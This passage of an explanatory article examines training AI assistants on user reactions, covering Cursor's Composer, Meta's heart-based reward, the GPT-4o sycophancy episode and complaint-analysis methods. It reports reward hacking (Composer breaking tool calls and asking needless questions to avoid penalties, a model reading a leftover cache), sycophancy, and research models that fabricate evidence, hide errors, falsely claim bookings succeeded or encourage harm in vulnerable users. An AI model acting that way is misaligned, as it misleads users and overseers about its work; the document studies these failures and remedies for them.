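so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, which changes the model's parameters in the direction

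average of (reward × ∇ log π(action | situation))

where the average covers actions taken by the current model. After an update, the old reactions no longer come from the current model, so Cursor has to release the new version to get accurate data for the next step. For Tab this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor's Composer does longer tasks. Given a request, it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe the cycle:

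1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. Software in the editor records how users react, and Cursor converts these reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
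5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint.

The process takes about five hours, so the training data can stay on-policy or nearly so. The post reports these changes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, and the post gives no error margins. If the changes are relative and 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, the improvement means about three fewer dissatisfied follow-ups per 1,000. A difference that small would need roughly 70,000 follow-ups in each group to be statistically significant. Cursor probably had many more, so chance may not be the main concern. Users might have complained less because they waited less, rather than because the code was better.

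It is also unclear how well Cursor measures satisfaction. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures the company uses to test the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals, and the other uses a language model to read the user's replies. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, and pasting in an error report as reliable evidence of failure. But changes of subject misled the detectors that Saito and colleagues tested, and Heule and Katz report no comparison with users' own judgements. Composer's reward may use different measures. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward in detail, but said the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad".

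Live training also gives less precise information than simulated training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, so the developer can compare its attempts. A user sees one attempt, and her bad reaction may mean that the response was poor or just that the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches of reactions for each update. Cursor also can't train a model from scratch this way because, as Cassano points out, people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback. Composer does most of its learning in simulated coding tasks before Cursor releases it.

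### Two missing penalties

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In both cases, the model found an action that the reward did not penalise.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty for failing. The following table uses invented numbers, with +1 for success and −1 for failure:

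| Action | Task with a 20% chance of success | Task with an 80% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid tool call | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Broken tool call, before the repair | No penalty (discarded) | No reward (discarded) |
| Broken tool call, after the repair | −1 | −1 |

Before the fix, a broken call was the better option only on the hard task. Jackson and colleagues describe the model as breaking the calls deliberately, but the behaviour could also emerge without any plan. Each failure made the model less likely to make valid attempts at hard tasks and more likely to do something else, so broken calls could become more common without ever earning a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

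The second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. If it wrote no code, it couldn't lose reward for bad code. With invented numbers again:

| Action | If the user would keep the code | If the user would reject it | Expected reward with a 30% chance of keeping |
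| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the code | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tab also earns 0 when it shows nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, whereas Composer's users had asked for code. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise every question heavily. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 per question would make writing the better choice whenever the chance of keeping the code was above 25%, rather than 50%. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, and Jackson and colleagues say its incentive to ask never reversed, so the rate of editing would have collapsed. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until editing stabilised, but they don't say what they changed.

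The share of edits that persist would have been a poor warning sign. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the resulting edits, while the other 40 are risky and users keep 30%. If Composer attempts them all, users keep 66 of 100 edits. If it asks questions instead of attempting the risky ones, they keep 54 of 60. The share rises from 66% to 90%, although users end up with less useful code.

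Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also easier to detect, because real users object to failures that a benchmark can miss. Easier detection is plausible for broken tool calls, which can leave a task visibly unfinished. Users are less likely to complain when the model asks a sensible-looking question instead of editing code, and Cursor caught that hack by tracking how often the model made edits.

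A slower cycle leaves more time for people to notice such changes. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. It tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it and runs an A/B test. Measuring the amount of useful output also helps. For Copilot's code completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. A model could raise its acceptance rate just by avoiding difficult suggestions, but users would probably keep fewer characters.

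### Love reactions at Meta

Meta trained its chatbot on approval instead of dissatisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used Love Reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to Meta AI's responses. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to return. When the share of responses given a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of a user still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

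Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would receive a heart. They treated responses without a heart as negative examples, even though most users who like a response presumably don't react to it. The model's average scores still correlated at 0.95 with real heart rates across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained a chatbot on the predicted hearts along with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared two weights on the hearts with a baseline that didn't use them.

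| | Baseline | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Love Reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Unlike Cursor, Meta published error margins. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is greater and the smaller gain might be due to chance. Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means only 28 more for every 100,000 responses.

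People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the greater weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly, sometimes when the user had typed only gibberish. One high-scoring response to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Both of Meta's heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, probably because hearts tended to come when a conversation closed. Composer had the opposite problem, since it learned to ask too many questions because doing so let it avoid a penalty.

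The clearest general change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so a system trained on such a signal may become more pleasant without becoming more accurate. This problem is best known from OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Han and colleagues reduced the harm by giving hearts a smaller weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The model might then still say goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

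### When agents work for hours

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Reactions would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

A five-hour cycle doesn't suit tasks of that length. If a task takes six hours, Cursor will have replaced the model before the user sees the result. Shorter tasks would also dominate the data. Suppose that half of all tasks take one hour and half take four, that they start at a steady rate, and that Cursor trains only on tasks that start and finish within the same five-hour cycle. It would include 80% of the short tasks but only 20% of the long ones, so four-fifths of the reactions would be to short tasks. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that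 Cursor is shortening its cycle for now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow. A longer cycle would also let the reward reflect whether code survives for a day, but Cursor would update the model less often.

Longer tasks make it harder to tell which action caused a bad result. Suppose the manager asks an agent to spend an afternoon comparing suppliers' contracts, and rejects the result. The agent may have opened the wrong contract at the start or miscalculated a discount at the end. If her rejection lowers the reward for every action, training will also discourage hours of sound work. Her judgement may also be less reliable on longer tasks. She would probably spot a wrong price in a single paragraph, but she could easily miss it in a forty-page comparison.

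Cursor's later *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) addresses part of this. It describes tasks that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong, and uses self-distillation to correct that step alone. This is close to SDPO, except that Cursor constructs the hint instead of taking it from the user's next message. The method corrects a mistake that the developer has already located, but the manager's complaint about the finished comparison may not show where the mistake occurred.

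Complaints can also influence training without serving directly as rewards. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) explains that Cursor sorts users' ratings and comments into types of weakness, which inform new tests and harder training tasks. A model can attempt such a task many times, and automatic tests can score each attempt without waiting for a user. But the developer has to make sure that passing the tests requires the skill users found lacking. When one training task asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild deleted code, the model recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

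## How complaints can fall while results get worse

If the assistant had left the price rise out of the manager's first summary, the summary would have been worse, but she would have had nothing to complain about. A developer who rewards an assistant for avoiding complaints may therefore teach it to omit bad news.

Training can lower the complaint rate by reducing failures or by making users less likely to notice or report them. The table starts from the rates of group A, then halves the complaint rate in three ways. In the last row, failures rise but users notice far fewer of them.

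| | Failure rate | Noticing rate | Reporting rate | Complaint rate | Failures with no complaint, per 10,000 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 25% | 2% | 800 |
| Fewer failures | 5% | 80% | 25% | 1% | 400 |
| Less noticing | 10% | 40% | 25% | 1% | 900 |
| Less reporting | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 1% | 900 |
| More failures, much less noticing | 15% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% | 1,425 |

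A developer who tracked only complaints would choose the last version, which fails most often. Concealment in that version cuts the chance that a failure draws a complaint from 20% to 5%, so training on complaints also penalises each failure only a quarter as much.

The reporting rate can fall even if users' opinions stay the same. This happened with Composer's broken tool calls while Cursor was discarding them. But most of the research and the best-known case concern whether users notice problems.

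### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Its replies also fuelled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

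An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the total weight, the candid response still wins by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both get 20%, the flattering response wins by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04. A developer who tested each signal separately would see no problem. (OpenAI's other changes were not necessarily reward signals, but they could have tipped the balance in a similar way.)

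The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) blames thumbs-up ratings more than OpenAI does. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback, but neither of the company's accounts describes the thumbs data as the sole cause.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Its A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they could easily miss a fault that training on thumbs ratings had helped to produce.

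OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend it monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

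Complaints helped expose the fault, but it is hard to say whether they were decisive. The Decoder describes a wave of complaints on social media before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. But expert testers had sensed a problem before release, and OpenAI doesn't say how much its internal signals contributed that weekend.

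The number of ChatGPT users may explain why complaints revealed a problem that the A/B test missed. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so if one in 100,000 had complained in public, there would have been 5,000 complaints, too few to move an average but enough to attract attention. Users could also compare many conversations, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually a reaction to one response. But Altman described the problem as "annoying", and a model that endorsed bad decisions in a more measured tone might have annoyed far fewer people.

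### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

It is hard to measure how often a model flatters people in ordinary conversation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers, so the model's errors could be measured separately from whether people noticed them. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then had people judge outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, while the ten programming students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

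People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The next table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The noticing rate is the share of wrong outputs that people did not approve.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Noticing rate before | Noticing rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
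| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

If users reported the same share of the failures they noticed, these drops alone would cut complaints by between 26% and 44%.

The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed an evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

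Wen and colleagues used models that are now old, with about seven billion parameters, and gave evaluators little time. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks. But its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot, and many users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Failures that users cannot see

Wen's evaluators could have found the errors with enough time and skill. But when an assistant works with tools in the background, the user may not have the evidence needed to find them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages.

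Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth +6, a failure with a visible error −3, and a failure with a hidden error −5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If half of all attempts succeed, then

true value of showing errors = 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

true value of hiding errors = 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5

When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so training on her judgements favours hiding them. She would rate showing errors higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 60%.

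Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent appears to do better than the best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they would overestimate that policy. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to be underestimated less. For example, a doctoral student might spend a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step. The complaint-rate formula leaves out the mistaken complaints that such an agent is avoiding. The researchers prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and the policies that look best are not actually the best, then training an agent on how well it appears to do leads to at least one of these two problems.

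A developer could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, training that accounted for the evaluators' exact beliefs found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar concealment in a language model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on feedback from users played by other language models. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded, carried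 on as if it had never tried, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking. A traveller with a false confirmation will find out by the time they reach the airport, but one who decides to stay at home may never notice the assistant's failure.

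### Harm to a small minority

Some users are easier than others to please with bad advice. Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations in which people talked about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. In one version, 98% of users gave better feedback for responsible advice, and 2% gave better feedback for encouragement to act on the urge. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. After training on this feedback, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

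Averages can easily hide this harm. Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 would involve these users, so even if the model gave harmful advice in all 200, the overall rate would be just 2%. These users would also give more thumbs-up than before, so an A/B test based on ratings would show an improvement. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored about the same as it had before training.

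The users were simulated, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people reward harmful advice, or how clearly they reveal this in conversation. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of such users without anyone pointing them out. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback.

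### Satisfaction that turns into regret

Some users notice a failure only after they have given their feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on ratings that a language model gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings it gave after a simulated outcome, such as learning whether a television had the required screen. Then 200 people each tried one version. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

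| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings wrongly claimed that two televisions had 8K screens, while the other said that none did.

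Advice about a quarrel may never produce an outcome as clear as whether a television has an 8K screen. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint of the same name describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

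The researchers couldn't know who was right in each quarrel. In a second experiment, 804 people read conflicts in which online readers had judged the person asking for advice to be wrong. The effects were larger, about two points for feeling in the right and 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Both experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show whether participants later damaged their relationships or regretted the advice.

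Evidence from real conversations suggests that some users regret such advice while others never question it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for what they call disempowerment potential. These are exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

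They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated over the previous year. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where the user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me".

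The low ratings partly result from the method, since the researchers counted expressions of regret as evidence that such harm had occurred. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative because they suggest that users did not notice the failure. They don't prove that users preferred to be misled, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate one. Sharma and colleagues add that people who regret acting on advice may never return to the conversation to complain, which lowers the reporting rate.

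### Protecting each rate

Delayed ratings keep the noticing rate from falling, because the outcome may reveal a failure that the response concealed. The experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this for purchases with a clear requirement. It also suggests that developers don't always have to wait for real outcomes, since simulated ones were enough to train the better chatbot. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the user, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain in that statement how it would measure it.

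However, waiting may reduce reporting. Suppose the failure rate is 15%, and a later survey restores the noticing rate to 80% but only 5% of users answer. The complaint rate would be 0.6%, lower than the 0.75% in the last row of the first table. The developer should instead calculate the share of respondents who are dissatisfied, which would be 12% if dissatisfied users are as likely to answer as everyone else. Even then, a delayed survey would miss people who still believe something false.

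An outcome check can find and record failures whether or not users notice or report them. The developer could compare a claimed booking with the airline's records, or run a program against a full set of tests. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators typically wrote two or three tests per program, while the full sets averaged 34 and caught errors that the evaluators had missed. Checking a sample of results can be enough for monitoring. If the developer checked 1,000 random results from each version, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% would produce about 50 extra failures, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. But a check of bookings would not flag the assistant that talks users out of travelling, because there would be no booking to check.

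A separate reward for accuracy targets the failure rate directly because it penalises errors even when nobody complains about them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the strongest evidence for any of the three remedies, but it comes from tasks with known correct answers, unlike requests for advice about a quarrel.

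The additional reward must also measure the fault itself. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated up to 32 responses to each of a set of prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the reward model chose among them. Choosing from more responses did little to change how often the answers were disempowering. Williams and colleagues added general safety data to their feedback training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

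If the developer simply adds a reward for accuracy to the reward for approval, enough approval can still offset an error. Counting approval only when a response meets a minimum standard of accuracy would prevent this, and Meta's researchers suggested a similar condition for hearts.

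## Using complaints to find faults and revise goals

A developer can have people read complaints, find out what went wrong, and then change the product, its tests or the written description of a good result. Turning complaints into a reward instead requires the developer to decide in advance what a complaint means. If several users object that summaries bury price rises, the developer can add a rule such as "Put anything that will cost the reader money near the top". Anyone can read that rule, argue with it or delete it. The rule will still need revising, because users' criteria shift as they see more results.

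### From complaint to repair

In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated weeks of complaints that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described very different symptoms because three product changes had reached different parts of the traffic at different times. Willison (2026) highlights the change of 26 March, when Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour, so that the session would resume faster. The clearing should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, all three problems were fixed by 20 April.

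Investigators start by grouping complaints, and it helps to do this by circumstances, such as version and feature, as well as by what users say. Suppose a developer normally receives 1,000 complaints a week, and a bug triples complaints in 2% of the traffic. The total rises only to 1,040, which could easily be chance, but the rise from 20 to 60 within the affected 2% almost certainly isn't. Anthropic faced this difficulty in late summer 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the first complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that the company's own checks missed the faults for too long.

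The investigator's next step is to reproduce the failure and find the conditions that cause it, since a complaint like "Claude is forgetful" describes only a symptom. For the March bug, she could leave one session idle for more than an hour, keep another active, and compare how well Claude remembers its earlier reasoning in each.

Once she knows the conditions, she can search the logs for sessions that meet them, whether or not the user complained. If 8,000 of 100,000 sessions resumed after an hour's break, she could rerun 200 of the 8,000 with and without the bug. If the bug made 120 of them clearly worse, it probably spoiled about 4,800 sessions. If 48 users complained, she can estimate directly that about one in 100 such failures draws a complaint.

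After the repair, the developer adds a test that resumes an idle session, then runs the test before every release. A new written rule needs tests too, including some for cases where the rule shouldn't apply. For example, one test could check that a summary of a report with no price changes doesn't open with the cost of the staff lunch.

### Coding complaints by problem and severity

Grouping is harder when a complaint is a long letter about several problems. Gillespie and Reader (2016), in *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, developed a method for letters sent to British hospitals. A reader checks each letter for seven categories of problem:

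| Domain | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical | Quality, safety |
| Management | Environment, institutional processes |
| Relationships | Listening, communication, respect and patient rights |

Readers rate each category from 0 (absent) to 3 (high severity), using written examples of each level. They must rely on the text and not judge the complainant's motives or right to complain. They also rate severity separately from harm, so a dangerous lapse that hurt nobody still counts as severe.

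Gillespie and Reader tested the tool with 14 people who had master's-level training in psychology but no clinical expertise. After five hours of training, each coded the same 125 letters. They found an average of 1.94 problems per letter, so recording only the main problem would miss about half. Agreement ranged from 0.69 for safety to 0.91 for respect and patient rights on Gwet's AC1, but only from 0.48 to 0.61 on the more conservative Fleiss' kappa. The measures differ because most letters don't mention most problems, and kappa largely discounts agreement that a problem is absent. Gillespie and Reader prefer AC1 for this kind of data, but a developer adopting the method should plan for the lower figures.

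Readers could not agree reliably on finer subcategories. The tool can therefore show that complaints about communication are rising, but someone still has to read the letters to find out which leaflet misled patients.

Rating severity helps because a raw count makes hospitals that invite complaints look worse. Gillespie and Reader suggest that the best pattern may be many mild complaints and few severe ones. A reply, *Healthcare Complaints* (2017), objects that using complaints to compare hospitals assumes that their volume and strength accurately reflect the standard of care. That is a good objection to ranking hospitals, but a weaker one to using complaints to decide where to look for faults. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway* uses complaints about family doctors in this second way. It takes each account at face value, even though individual investigations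 don't uphold many complaints.

Complaints can also reveal problems in areas that an organisation monitors badly. Gillespie and Reader later applied the tool to national data and found such blind spots before patients were admitted and after they went home (summarised in PSL Hub, 2018). A chat assistant's developer has a similar blind spot after the manager closes the window and sends her summary to the board.

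### Testing whether a group is over-represented

If one group sends more than its share of the coded complaints, the developer needs to know whether that could be chance and whether it means the group suffers more failures. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems never deliberately combine their reports, and seem to have had little effect as a result. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine reports as they arrive.

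For each group, let μ₀ be its share of all users and μ its share of reports. The developer picks a factor β and tests

null hypothesis: μ < β × μ₀

alternative: μ > β × μ₀

If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that the group sends more than 20% of reports.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the developer looks once, at a fixed amount of data. If she looks after every report and at dozens of groups, chance will eventually produce a false alarm. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues describe avoids this by betting against the null hypothesis. Each group starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each new report multiplies it by

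1 + λ × (1 − β × μ₀) if the person belongs to the group

1 − λ × β × μ₀ if not

where λ sets the size of the bet. In the example, with λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs.

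To keep the chance of any false alarm below α across k groups, the developer flags a group when its money reaches k/α. With 29 groups and α at 10%, the threshold is 290. A group that actually sends 40% of reports would typically reach it after about 80 reports. (The real test adjusts λ as it goes, to reach the threshold sooner.)

A flag shows that a group is over-represented among reports, which isn't the same as suffering more harm. To connect the two, Dai and colleagues compare the number of reports with the number of harmful events. If this ratio is at most b times as high in the group as in the whole population, then

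group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β / b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, a flagged group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

A wrong value of b can reverse the conclusion. Suppose groups A and B, from the earlier discussion of silence, each contain half the users. A's failure rate is 10% and B's is 20%, but A sends two-thirds of the complaints, so a test with β at 1.2 would eventually flag A. A developer who assumed equal reporting (b = 1) would conclude that A's failure rate was at least 20% above average, when it is a third below. With the correct value, b = 2, the bound falls to 0.6 times the average, which is no cause for alarm. The test would still almost never flag B, the group that needs help, because B sends fewer complaints than its share of users. Estimating b requires evidence from outside the complaints, such as the log counts described above.

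Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines can cause, mostly in young men. They took the reports from VAERS, the American database of vaccine side effects, in the order they arrived. They set β at 2 or more, assuming that no group would make mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The betting test with β at 2 would have flagged them on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 took longer to flag, partly because the United States did not authorise vaccines for ages 12 to 15 until May.

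This was a test in hindsight, since the researchers already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have alerted a database's administrators to the condition. Unlike most complaint systems, VAERS also receives mandatory reports from healthcare professionals and manufacturers.

A second experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. It counted a loan refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and it covered 115 groups defined by age, sex and race. The next table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed to flag its first group.

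| Who was most likely to report a refusal | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The alarm came sooner when more of the reports were mistaken. Even so, the first group flagged had on average between 1.65 and 1.98 times the usual rate of harm. A faster test with a weaker guarantee was less dependable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had only 1.05 times the average rate of harm.

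A chat assistant's developer may not know users' age or race, but she knows exactly what share of sessions use each version, language or feature. The method would therefore suit a search for bugs, and might have flagged resumed sessions in Claude Code. It is less suited to organised protests, because the basic test treats reports as independent.

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update it had withdrawn in April. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, while *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) says within days.

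OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, then retired it on 13 February 2026. In its 29 January announcement, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the protesters' feedback had shaped the personality, creative abilities and tone controls of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026).

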